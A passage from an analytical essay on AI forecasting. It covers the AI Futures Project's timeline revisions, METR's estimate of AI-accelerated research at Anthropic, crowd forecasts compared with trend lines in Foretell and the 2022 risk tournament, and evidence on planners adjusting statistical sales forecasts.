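| Uplift today is 4, as in the staff survey | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, the bottom of METR's range | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
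| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Current uplift makes the largest difference, and researchers could in principle measure it today. The required uplift matters less, though it sounds far more speculative. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, because the last few doublings each add so much uplift.

Progress in the full simulation is somewhat faster than in this calculation because the doubling time shortens as AI takes over a larger share of coding tasks and speeds up the research behind the next model.

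### What each author changed by hand

After the mixture was calculated, Kokotajlo made almost no judgmental adjustments. He moved the simulation's date one month earlier, because progress measured against AI 2027 pointed to an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and he narrowed the distribution slightly.

Lifland pushed his forecast later for two reasons. The simulation assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms, and he suspected that data would slow progress more than this assumption implies. He also distrusted the simulation itself. The earlier model behind AI 2027 had given a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an Automated Coder. Lifland had chosen 2030 to allow for unknown problems, and in August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made the same kind of adjustment to the new simulation's forecast, but a smaller one because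 the group had tested this simulation more thoroughly.

Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the simulation was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%. This moved about ten percentage points from before 2030 to after 2035 and left the chance of arrival between those dates at about 20%. Some of his considerations favored an earlier arrival. The simulation's compute inputs dated from the previous December, and he had since come to expect more investment in AI.

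| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The authors nearly agree on the earliest plausible dates but disagree by 40 years on the latest, which adjustments made by judgment for unknown problems can change the most.

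### Leaving politics out

All of these dates hold only if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The group adopted that condition in August. Until then, its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. The group admitted that its members hadn't thought much about it, and that "some of us were explicitly assuming the opposite". Anyone who combined the earlier forecasts with a separate estimate of political risk might therefore have counted that risk twice for some forecasters and once for others.

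The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* complained about this gap before the decision. It accepts that a model may leave out shocks from outside AI, but asks forecasters to flag the omission clearly and estimate how likely such shocks are. It criticises the AI Futures Project by name because the project's overall forecasts didn't mention a war. China and the United States could just as well fight over Taiwan for older reasons, before either government pays much attention to advanced AI, but forecasters tend to assume that AI would be the cause. *AI 2027*, for example, had Chinese leaders consider an invasion in response to America's lead in compute.

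The August decision meets half of this demand, since the group now flags the condition but doesn't estimate how likely it is to fail. The group argues that a forecast of what is technically feasible is more informative than an attempt to weigh various levels of slowdown. This is reasonable, because a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen if it doesn't, and a date that already includes a guess about its own decision is little use to it. Experts on China or capital markets can also add their own probabilities to a conditional forecast, and they probably know more about those subjects than the group does.

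But most readers want to know when the milestone will actually arrive, and they have to do that addition themselves. Suppose a reader gives a 25% chance to a serious slowdown before 2030, whatever its cause, and thinks an Automated Coder would then have only a 20% chance of arriving by January 2030. Halstead's 60% covers the other branch, so the overall probability is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

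The omission matters more the later a forecaster expects the milestone. With an 8% chance of a serious shock each year, about 10% of futures would include one before Kokotajlo's median date, compared with about 25% before Lifland's. According to the essay, ignoring an unrelated war was more reasonable when forecasters expected the decisive events in 2027 than when they expected them in the 2030s.

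The simple sum applies the same 25% to fast and slow futures, which is a weakness because politics also responds to AI. In *AI 2027*, China steals OpenBrain's model because the company is close to automating its coding. Governments are also more likely to impose a pause in futures where AI advances quickly, and those futures contribute most of the early probability.

The group's forecasts still include some economic judgments. The simulation requires a projected path for compute, and the group expects growth in training compute and staff to slow. Since August, the simulation has also explicitly modeled the leading system's training run so that the group can estimate the effects of a policy that limits compute. A political judgment could enter the forecast through this part of the simulation, much as it enters Whitfill and colleagues' formula.

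### How AI 2027 compares with events

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, could grade it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, they calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 100% means as fast as predicted and 50% means half as fast. In February 2026, they put the overall pace at about 65%. A preliminary update in July raised it to 75%, and by August the group's range was 70–90%, depending on which quantities it included and how it averaged them.

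The single figure combines very different results. The story had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation hit $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story. The amount by which AI speeds up AI software research fell far behind the prediction, but mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it was when the story began.

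Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the pace to estimate dates. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, it ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. This economic judgment moved the dates between half a year and a year later than the simple extrapolation.

The story's clearest political miss was its prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and make acquiring compute a high priority. By August 2026, the authors had seen no sign of this and counted it as a miss, though they noted that they aren't experts on China. The technical predictions about China were much more accurate. The story put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the group's August estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index was about seven months. The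 authors still thought the story's figure for China's share of compute, 12%, seemed reasonable.

One miss doesn't prove that the group is bad at forecasting politics. In a scenario written in August 2021, Kokotajlo predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, and the United States imposed them 14 months later. It is hard to tell from one success and one failure how much weight his political forecasts deserve.

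In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explained that he and his coauthors had tried to choose the most likely outcome for big questions such as government involvement. He pointed out that doing this at every step makes a story too uneventful. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that it doesn't happen, but the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. Lifland thinks they probably should have included more surprising events, even though critics would have attacked each one as far-fetched.

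The story was also only partly based on the numerical forecasts. The team made its compute forecasts early and used them directly in the story. The forecasts of when AI would reach each milestone came later, when moving the story's events by a year would have meant rewriting much of it. These later forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning, so the story's dates aren't the output of a model.

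### The November 2026 revision

The group's forecasts changed far more in November than in August because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. A small METR team had spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal benchmark scores, computing records and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team's main public measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models that the company hasn't released. METR inferred that the pace of progress had doubled, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

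Outsiders can't see most of what METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. According to Lorica, the estimate from public evidence ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. That is roughly what METR's 80% share for AI implies on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The update also put this kind of acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the group had judged reality to be behind the scenario. Less than three months before the update, the group had published a forecast in which even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation, the most aggressive of the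 three, put the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November below 4%.

A result that a model gave less than a 4% chance should lower confidence in the model, but how much depends on the alternatives. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure of Kokotajlo's version and put the other 20% on models that gave such an acceleration a 30% chance. After seeing the acceleration, the forecaster should be only about 35% sure of Kokotajlo's version. The drop would be smaller if the acceleration itself were in doubt, as it partly is. The same calculation starting from 1.4 instead of 2 gives AI a factor of only about 1.3. That is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

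Instead of abandoning the simulation, Lifland and colleagues filtered it. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI's acceleration was about 1.7 in November 2026 and looked at what happened next. They also extended several simpler trends, including one in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Simulation, filtered to match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |
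| Straight line through recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labor uplift | mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the most suspicion because filtering relies on a small, extreme set of simulated futures. In the typical one, AI already matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most futures that passed the first filter.

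All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts METR's estimate but doesn't go as far, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He argues that when growth is accelerating, a small error in the rate can throw the predicted date off by a lot. He also thinks much of the November revision was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

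### Model error and political error

The group's successive medians for an Automated Coder show how large the model errors were:

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | New simulation, with less help from AI in early research |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, more useful coding agents |
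| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue anchors, progress close to *AI 2027* |

In November, Lifland expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, more than two years before his August date for an Automated Coder. All of these changes came from new measurements and from assumptions about how much AI helps researchers, not from a war, law or market crash. In December 2025, the group had made its dates three to five years later than those of the *AI 2027* model, largely because it expected less of that help before coding was fully automated. METR's estimate suggests that this change was in the wrong direction.

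The hand adjustments look no better. Lifland and Halstead both moved their August forecasts to later dates to allow for unknown problems, but after three months both expected much earlier dates. Unknown factors can speed progress up as well as slow it down. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had been too slow over the previous 18 months, so caution about a model doesn't automatically justify a later date.

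If a political shock had halved compute growth in August 2026, and growth in uplift had halved with it, Kokotajlo's wait of 21 months would have become 42. That 21-month delay is nearly as large as the revision to Lifland's forecast, which moved by two years or more. A 25% chance of such a shock gives an expected delay of only about five months.

This comparison probably understates political error. The period included no blockade or halt to AI development, the kind of event that could have made the forecasts fail. A deliberate pause could also last much longer than 21 months, and the November update calls for AI companies to pause. If they do so in 2027, the condition attached to the group's forecast for that year won't be met, and nobody will be able to score the forecast.

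The August forecast was conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, while the November forecast was conditional on there being no "substantial deliberate slowdown". Taken literally, the November condition would still be met if there were a war over Taiwan or an investment crash, since neither is a deliberate attempt to slow AI. If either happened and the milestone came late, the November forecast would be wrong, whereas the August forecast would no longer apply.

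Short-term forecasts of the model's internal quantities are much easier to score. The group found a serious problem in its simulation within three months because the simulation gave a probability for AI's acceleration in November 2026 as well as for milestones years away. Such forecasts can expose errors in the model before a political shock makes the results hard to interpret.

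## People compared with trend lines on AI and US–China measures

The AI Futures Project's record covers only a few forecasters, and most of the milestones they forecast are still ahead. Two larger projects collected shorter-term forecasts from many people, and enough outcomes are now known to compare them with a simple trend line. The crowd beat the trend in the first project, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University ran in 2020 and 2021. In the second, a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, participants badly underestimated AI progress and did not beat the trend.

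One possible explanation is that judgment improves forecasts of quantities that governments influence, such as trade, but worsens forecasts of benchmark scores. The detailed results support only part of this explanation.

### How Foretell measured surprise

CSET's project, Foretell, began with three scenarios for 2025, which differ in whether US–China tensions rise and whether the AI industry booms (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020, *Future Indices*). Nobody can score a scenario directly, so the team looked for nearer-term signs of each one. Rising tensions, for example, should affect trade, visas for Chinese nationals and American opinion of China. About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students in relevant fields, signed up to forecast these measures and could see their past values.

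CSET compared the crowd's forecasts with projections from an exponential smoothing algorithm, which extends a series' recent level and trend and gives the newest data the most weight. The distance from the projection, divided by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, is the trend departure:

trend departure = (value − projection) / width of the 95% interval.

Dividing each departure by the width of the interval puts steady and erratic series on the same scale. US–China trade in 2019 was $109 billion below the projection. Trade had been steady until then, so the interval was $71 billion wide and the scaled departure was −1.5. For 2021, the crowd forecast a larger shortfall of $142 billion, but the 2019 drop had widened the interval to $156 billion, so the scaled departure was −0.9.

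For trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd's mean forecast was $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. The crowd correctly expected trade to fall below the trend but overestimated the shortfall. Measured in interval widths, the actual departure from the projection was −75/151, or −0.5, and the crowd's forecast departure was −125/151, or −0.8. The projection's error was therefore 0.5, and the crowd's error was 0.3, the difference between the two departures.

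### Sixteen results from a pandemic year

When 16 of these questions had resolved, CSET found a mean error of 0.28 for the crowd and 0.54 for the projections. The crowd was more accurate on nine measures, less accurate on two and tied on five (errors within 0.1 of each other counted as ties). Another CSET version of the analysis gives the crowd a smaller lead, with a mean error of 0.34 against 0.55 and eight wins, three losses and five ties. The two versions differ on the Defense Department's AI contracts, among other things. In one, spending on contracts rose above the projection, as the crowd expected, and in the other it fell below.

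The next table groups the 16 results from the first version in two ways. The averages use CSET's rounded figures, with one apparent misprint corrected.

| Measures | Number | Projection's mean error | Crowd's mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large departure from trend | 2 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| Moderate departure | 10 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| No departure | 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| US–China relations and defence spending | 5 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
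| All other measures | 11 | 0.49 | 0.23 |

The projection necessarily does badly in the first row, because its error equals the size of the departure from trend. The third row is more informative because it shows that the crowd did no worse than the projection when a series stayed on trend. The crowd's advantage therefore didn't come from predicting shocks everywhere.

About two thirds of the crowd's total advantage came from three measures: the share of software engineering jobs open to remote work, news articles about privacy and security, and the share of O-1 visas (for people of extraordinary ability) that went to Chinese nationals. The pandemic explains much of the advantage on remote work. Forecasters in 2020 knew that offices had closed, but a projection from earlier data couldn't take the closures into account. This is a real advantage of human judgment, but it would probably be smaller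 in a calmer year.

CSET also warns that the sample is small and that the forecasts covered periods of different lengths. Some questions stayed open during the period being forecast, so people may have seen part of the answer. For the questions where this seemed most likely, CSET checked earlier crowd forecasts and found no material difference.

For trade, averaging the crowd's forecast with the projection would have given $572.5 billion, only $12.5 billion too high. Across all 16 measures, however, averaging would have had an error of about 0.38, worse than the crowd alone. The forecasters had already seen the past values, so an equal-weight average counts the trend twice. CSET saw no evidence that the crowd generally gave the projection too much or too little weight.

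The last two rows of the table are evidence against the idea that judgment is especially useful for policy. The crowd cut the projection's error by 45% on the five political measures and by 54% on the others (37% excluding the remote work question). It was almost exactly right about the number of AI publications and the share of jobs requiring machine learning skills, both of which fell below trend. Its mistakes included expecting funding for facial recognition companies and critical news coverage of the technology to stay close to their trends, when both fell. None of the 16 questions was about a benchmark score.

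### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the tournament over four months, ending at the end of October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The other 89 were experts, some in AI and others in fields such as nuclear and biological risk.

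*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the forecasting exercise worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone could revise their forecasts after a second debate. The organisers also offered prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better. Questions about the distant future used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This gives participants a reason to take the questions seriously, but it can't expose a mistake that the whole group shares.

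Debate didn't always reduce disagreement. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the spread in superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered that question.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

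| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually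 captured.

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm and none that it beat the trend algorithm.

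This doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted AI better, because the comparison pools AI with weapons and climate technology. The institute also explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Benchmark scores moved quickly, so a no-change forecast would have done very badly on MATH.

Superforecasters had made the same mistake in a contest that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, when both they and AI experts underestimated benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that by the second year machine learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters still guessed too low. Feedback on the first year's forecasts seems to have helped the forecasters who knew the subject.

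The main contrary evidence comes from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. It analysed all of its AI forecasts and found that its community clearly outperformed naive baselines, but these are easier to beat than a trend fitted to the data.

### The same people, 53% and 3.75%

The tournament also produced an odd result about forecasting with a model. In May 2023, Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, a model that forecasts when AI will become transformative. It estimates how much compute transformative AI needs by using scaling laws, which relate an AI model's performance to the compute used to train it. It then projects spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate when a developer could have that much compute.

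In a companion analysis, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced three of Epoch's inputs with the tournament participants' forecasts:

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress per year | 1.6–4.5 times | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
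| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2070 when asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since Epoch's are 80% intervals and the participants' are 90% intervals built from median answers, but the gap in spending growth is too large for that to matter. Spending would nearly triple in a decade at 11% a year, the top of the superforecasters' range, and grow 19-fold at 34%, the bottom of Epoch's. Spending growth affected the results more than any other input.

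The participants had economic reasons for expecting slow growth. One team thought the days of "easy money" might be over and pointed to cutbacks at Meta and Google. Another observed that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. A third found that a published trend implied a training run of $0.2–1.5 billion in 2021, when GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, so it had good reason to distrust that trend. Some participants mentioned competition between the United States and China as a reason for higher spending. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament closed, and spending on AI rose sharply.

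Even with these cautious inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance at 3.75%. Part of the gap comes from the definition. The model estimates when AI will reach human-level performance on a transformative task, whereas the survey asked about a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Growth on that scale would also require companies to adopt the technology, governments to allow it, and the rest of the economy to keep up. Treating growth as impossible without the capability,

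P(growth by 2070) = P(capability by 2070) × P(growth by 2070, given the capability).

To make 53% and 3.75% consistent, the last term has to be about 7%. Someone could believe that, but they would have to be nearly certain that something will stop human-level AI from transforming the economy, or delay the effect past 2070. The superforecasters' other answers suggest a weaker version of this view. They gave a 13% chance to AI that could cheaply replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation, by 2070, which is more than three times their 3.75% for growth but still far below 53%.

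The model could also be wrong. Participants supplied only some of its inputs. They never agreed to the others, or to the idea that the compute needed for transformative AI can be estimated from scaling laws. Cotra's older biological anchors model, which estimates that compute from comparisons with biology, gives about 35% by 2070 with superforecasters' inputs. Switching models thus changes the estimate by 18 percentage points. Epoch's researchers described the Direct Approach's results as an illustration of what extrapolation implies rather than their overall view. A person answering the question directly can allow for wars, regulation and technical dead ends that the model omits.

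But the direct answers have problems too. The superforecasters' median probability of 15% growth was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, even though an event can't become less likely when it has 30 more years to happen. About 26% of them gave artificial general intelligence at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The survey, unlike the tournament, offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion.

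The gap raises a question that the participants never had to answer: what would stop the technology, or its economic effects, if compute grew and algorithms improved as they expected? A forecaster who prefers the low number should be able to list those obstacles and give each a probability. The gap alone doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys, so their errors probably weren't due to rushing.

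In late 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years early. It solved five of 15 problems, so luck could have affected the exact score.

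Todd, a member of the panel, was more optimistic than most but still underestimated progress. In August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He blames two habits. First, when progress sped up in 2024, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he thought in percentage points. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the equivalent gain from a score of 10% would bring it to about 20%, but someone who adds two points would expect 12%. Forecasters can easily avoid this second mistake by making any adjustment on the scale on which the trend is a straight line.

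The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon show more precisely how people depart from a trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

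METR's two doubling times from January, though measured on 50% horizons, give a rough comparison:

| Forecast for the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Hours |
|---|---|
| Median expert | 3.4 |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 |
| Trend since 2019 (doubling every 196.5 days) | 3.7 |
| Trend since 2023 (doubling every 130.8 days) | 5.8 |
| Todd's own forecast | 6 |

The panel's medians were close to the slow trend, and Todd's forecast was close to the fast one. The panel seems to have erred more by choosing the wrong historical period than by misjudging politics. An algorithm fitted to the whole record would have made nearly the same mistake.

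Forecasters could be much further off when they had no data series to extend. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

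Forecasts of economic quantities had mixed results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for frontier companies may turn out too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Forecasters overestimated progress less often than they underestimated it, though the measured predictions in *AI 2027* have come true more slowly than forecast.

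The 2026 survey also shows that superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. For AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, the superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Both of these later dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. The panel's record on benchmarks is a reason to suspect that both dates are too late, but not a strong one, because short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risks.

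### Does the kind of series matter?

Judgment has a poor record on benchmarks. In the tournament and on the panel, the typical forecaster guessed too low on MATH, MMLU, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. Low guesses alone don't prove that judgment made the forecasts less accurate, since a trend line might also have been too low, as the line through the whole record was in the time-horizon example.

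The other half of the hypothesis, that judgment helps on series affected by policy, has weaker support. Foretell's crowd beat the projections on trade and visas, but its advantage was about as large on measures that had little to do with government. Clean hydrogen and carbon capture depend heavily on subsidies, and forecasters were far too optimistic about both. Their views on investment also led them to misjudge the cost of training runs.

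A better explanation may be whether the forecaster knows about a specific event that directly affects the series but isn't reflected in the past data. Office closures had an obvious effect on remote job advertisements. In the tournament, by contrast, one team expected algorithmic progress to slow because such rapid rates "usually revert to the mean", a general expectation about trends rather than news about AI. The cutbacks at Meta and Google were real news, but they were only loosely connected to the cost of the largest training run, and competition for better models mattered more.

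Nobody has tested this explanation properly. Foretell's questions mostly resolved within about a year, while the tournament's took two or three. The forecasters also differed, as did the trend lines they were compared with. A fair test would give the same people both kinds of question over the same period and fix the statistical forecasts in advance.

Until someone runs that test, a signed export rule with a known effect on chip deliveries is a better reason to adjust a forecast of METR's time horizon away from the trend than a sense that a doubling time of 3.6 months is too fast to last. The fast growth will end eventually, but the forecasters who assumed in 2022 and 2025 that it was about to end were wrong both times.

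## Planners who adjust statistical sales forecasts

Sales planning provides thousands of tests of whether people should adjust statistical forecasts. Every week or month, a company's software forecasts how many units of each product will sell, and planners can change the forecast before the company orders stock. The sales figures soon show whether the change helped. AI forecasters who adjust a trend by hand, as Lifland and Halstead did, have almost no such record.

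The standard study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), covers four British-based companies: a national retailer that forecast weekly, and makers of pharmaceuticals, food and cleaning products that forecast monthly. An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives detailed results for 66,068 one-period-ahead forecasts of 1,536 products. The manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of the software's forecasts. The retailer's planners changed only 8–14%, partly because four people had to handle over 26,000 forecasts each week.

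### Direction and size

The table compares the software's error with the error after the planners' changes, as a percentage of actual sales.

| Planners' change | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
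| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Downward changes improved accuracy on every measure. At the manufacturers, upward changes reduced the median error but raised the mean, because a few of them made the forecasts much worse. Upward and downward changes together cut the manufacturers' mean error by 3.6 percentage points, according to Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. The paper's table implies that making only the downward changes would have cut it by about 9 points over the same forecasts.

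Part of the gap between upward and downward changes comes from how the study measures error. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of actual sales, while one that is too high can miss by several hundred percent. But at the manufacturers, upward changes also moved the forecast away from actual sales more often (34% of the time, compared with 28% for downward changes).

Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for planners' less realistic judgment when they raise forecasts. Planners agree on their forecasts in meetings with sales and marketing staff, who tend to believe in their own promotions. To lower a forecast, planners have to accept bad news, which they seem to judge more realistically. They also tended to lower forecasts by too little, but this mistake is fairly safe because a change in the right direction that doesn't go far enough always reduces the error.

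Large changes are more likely than small ones to move a forecast in the right direction. Planners usually make a large change only when they have solid information, such as a confirmed promotion, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Many small changes are hedges based on doubtful information, or tweaks by people who see patterns in random movements. At the manufacturers, the larger half of upward changes went in the right direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the smaller half. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%.

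Small adjustments can't reduce accuracy much, though. When Fildes and colleagues removed the smallest half of the adjustments in a test on later data, accuracy didn't reliably improve. Their main drawback is the time they take. The pharmaceutical company spent about 80 person-hours a month in forecast meetings. SAS's *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change (1 of 2)* (2020) reports that just 51.3% of the company's adjustments improved accuracy, and fewer than 45% of the smallest did.

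The retailer's upward changes look very bad partly because its planners were often estimating how much to stock rather than the most likely sales. If the software forecast sales of 500 units, they might enter 550 so that the shops wouldn't run out, which may be a sensible stock level. The software's forecasts were also poor. Repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software or the planners, so some of the helpful downward changes only corrected bad software forecasts.

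### The same adjustment, halved

Suppose the software forecasts 600 units and a planner raises this to 650 because of a promotion. Halving the change gives 625.

| Actual sales | Error at 600 | Error at 650 | Error at 625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 20 | 70 | 45 |
| 630 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| 700 | 100 | 50 | 75 |

Halving the planner's adjustment adds less error when the planner is wrong but improves the forecast less when the planner is right. The halved adjustment is more accurate than the full one whenever the forecast needed less than three quarters of the full change, which here means sales below 637.5.

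In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) combined simple statistical models with managers' forecasts in five business settings. The combined forecast always beat both the model and the manager. On average, it raised R², the share of variation that the forecast explains, by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two. They proposed giving the model and the manager 50% weight each.

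The rule is meant for forecasts that people and models make independently. The planners in the four companies had already seen the software's number, so averaging the two just shrinks the planner's change. Whether that helps depends on how reliable the changes are. Let ε be the software's error (forecast minus actual sales), η the planner's change, and k the fraction of the change that the company keeps. The variance of the final error is

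σ_ε² + k²σ_η² + 2k·cov(ε, η),

and it is smallest when

k = −cov(ε, η) / σ_η².

The middle term of the variance is the noise that the planner adds. The last term is negative when the planner tends to correct the software's mistakes. When average bias is small, applying the planner's full change helps only if the best k is above ½, and applying half the change is better than applying all of it if the best k is below ¾.

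Fildes and colleagues estimated similar weights by regression. The best weight for the manufacturers' upward changes was 0.45, so halving them was about right. The best weight for their downward changes was 0.99, so the manufacturers should have kept those in full. The retailer's best weights were 0.27 for upward changes and 0.62 for downward changes.

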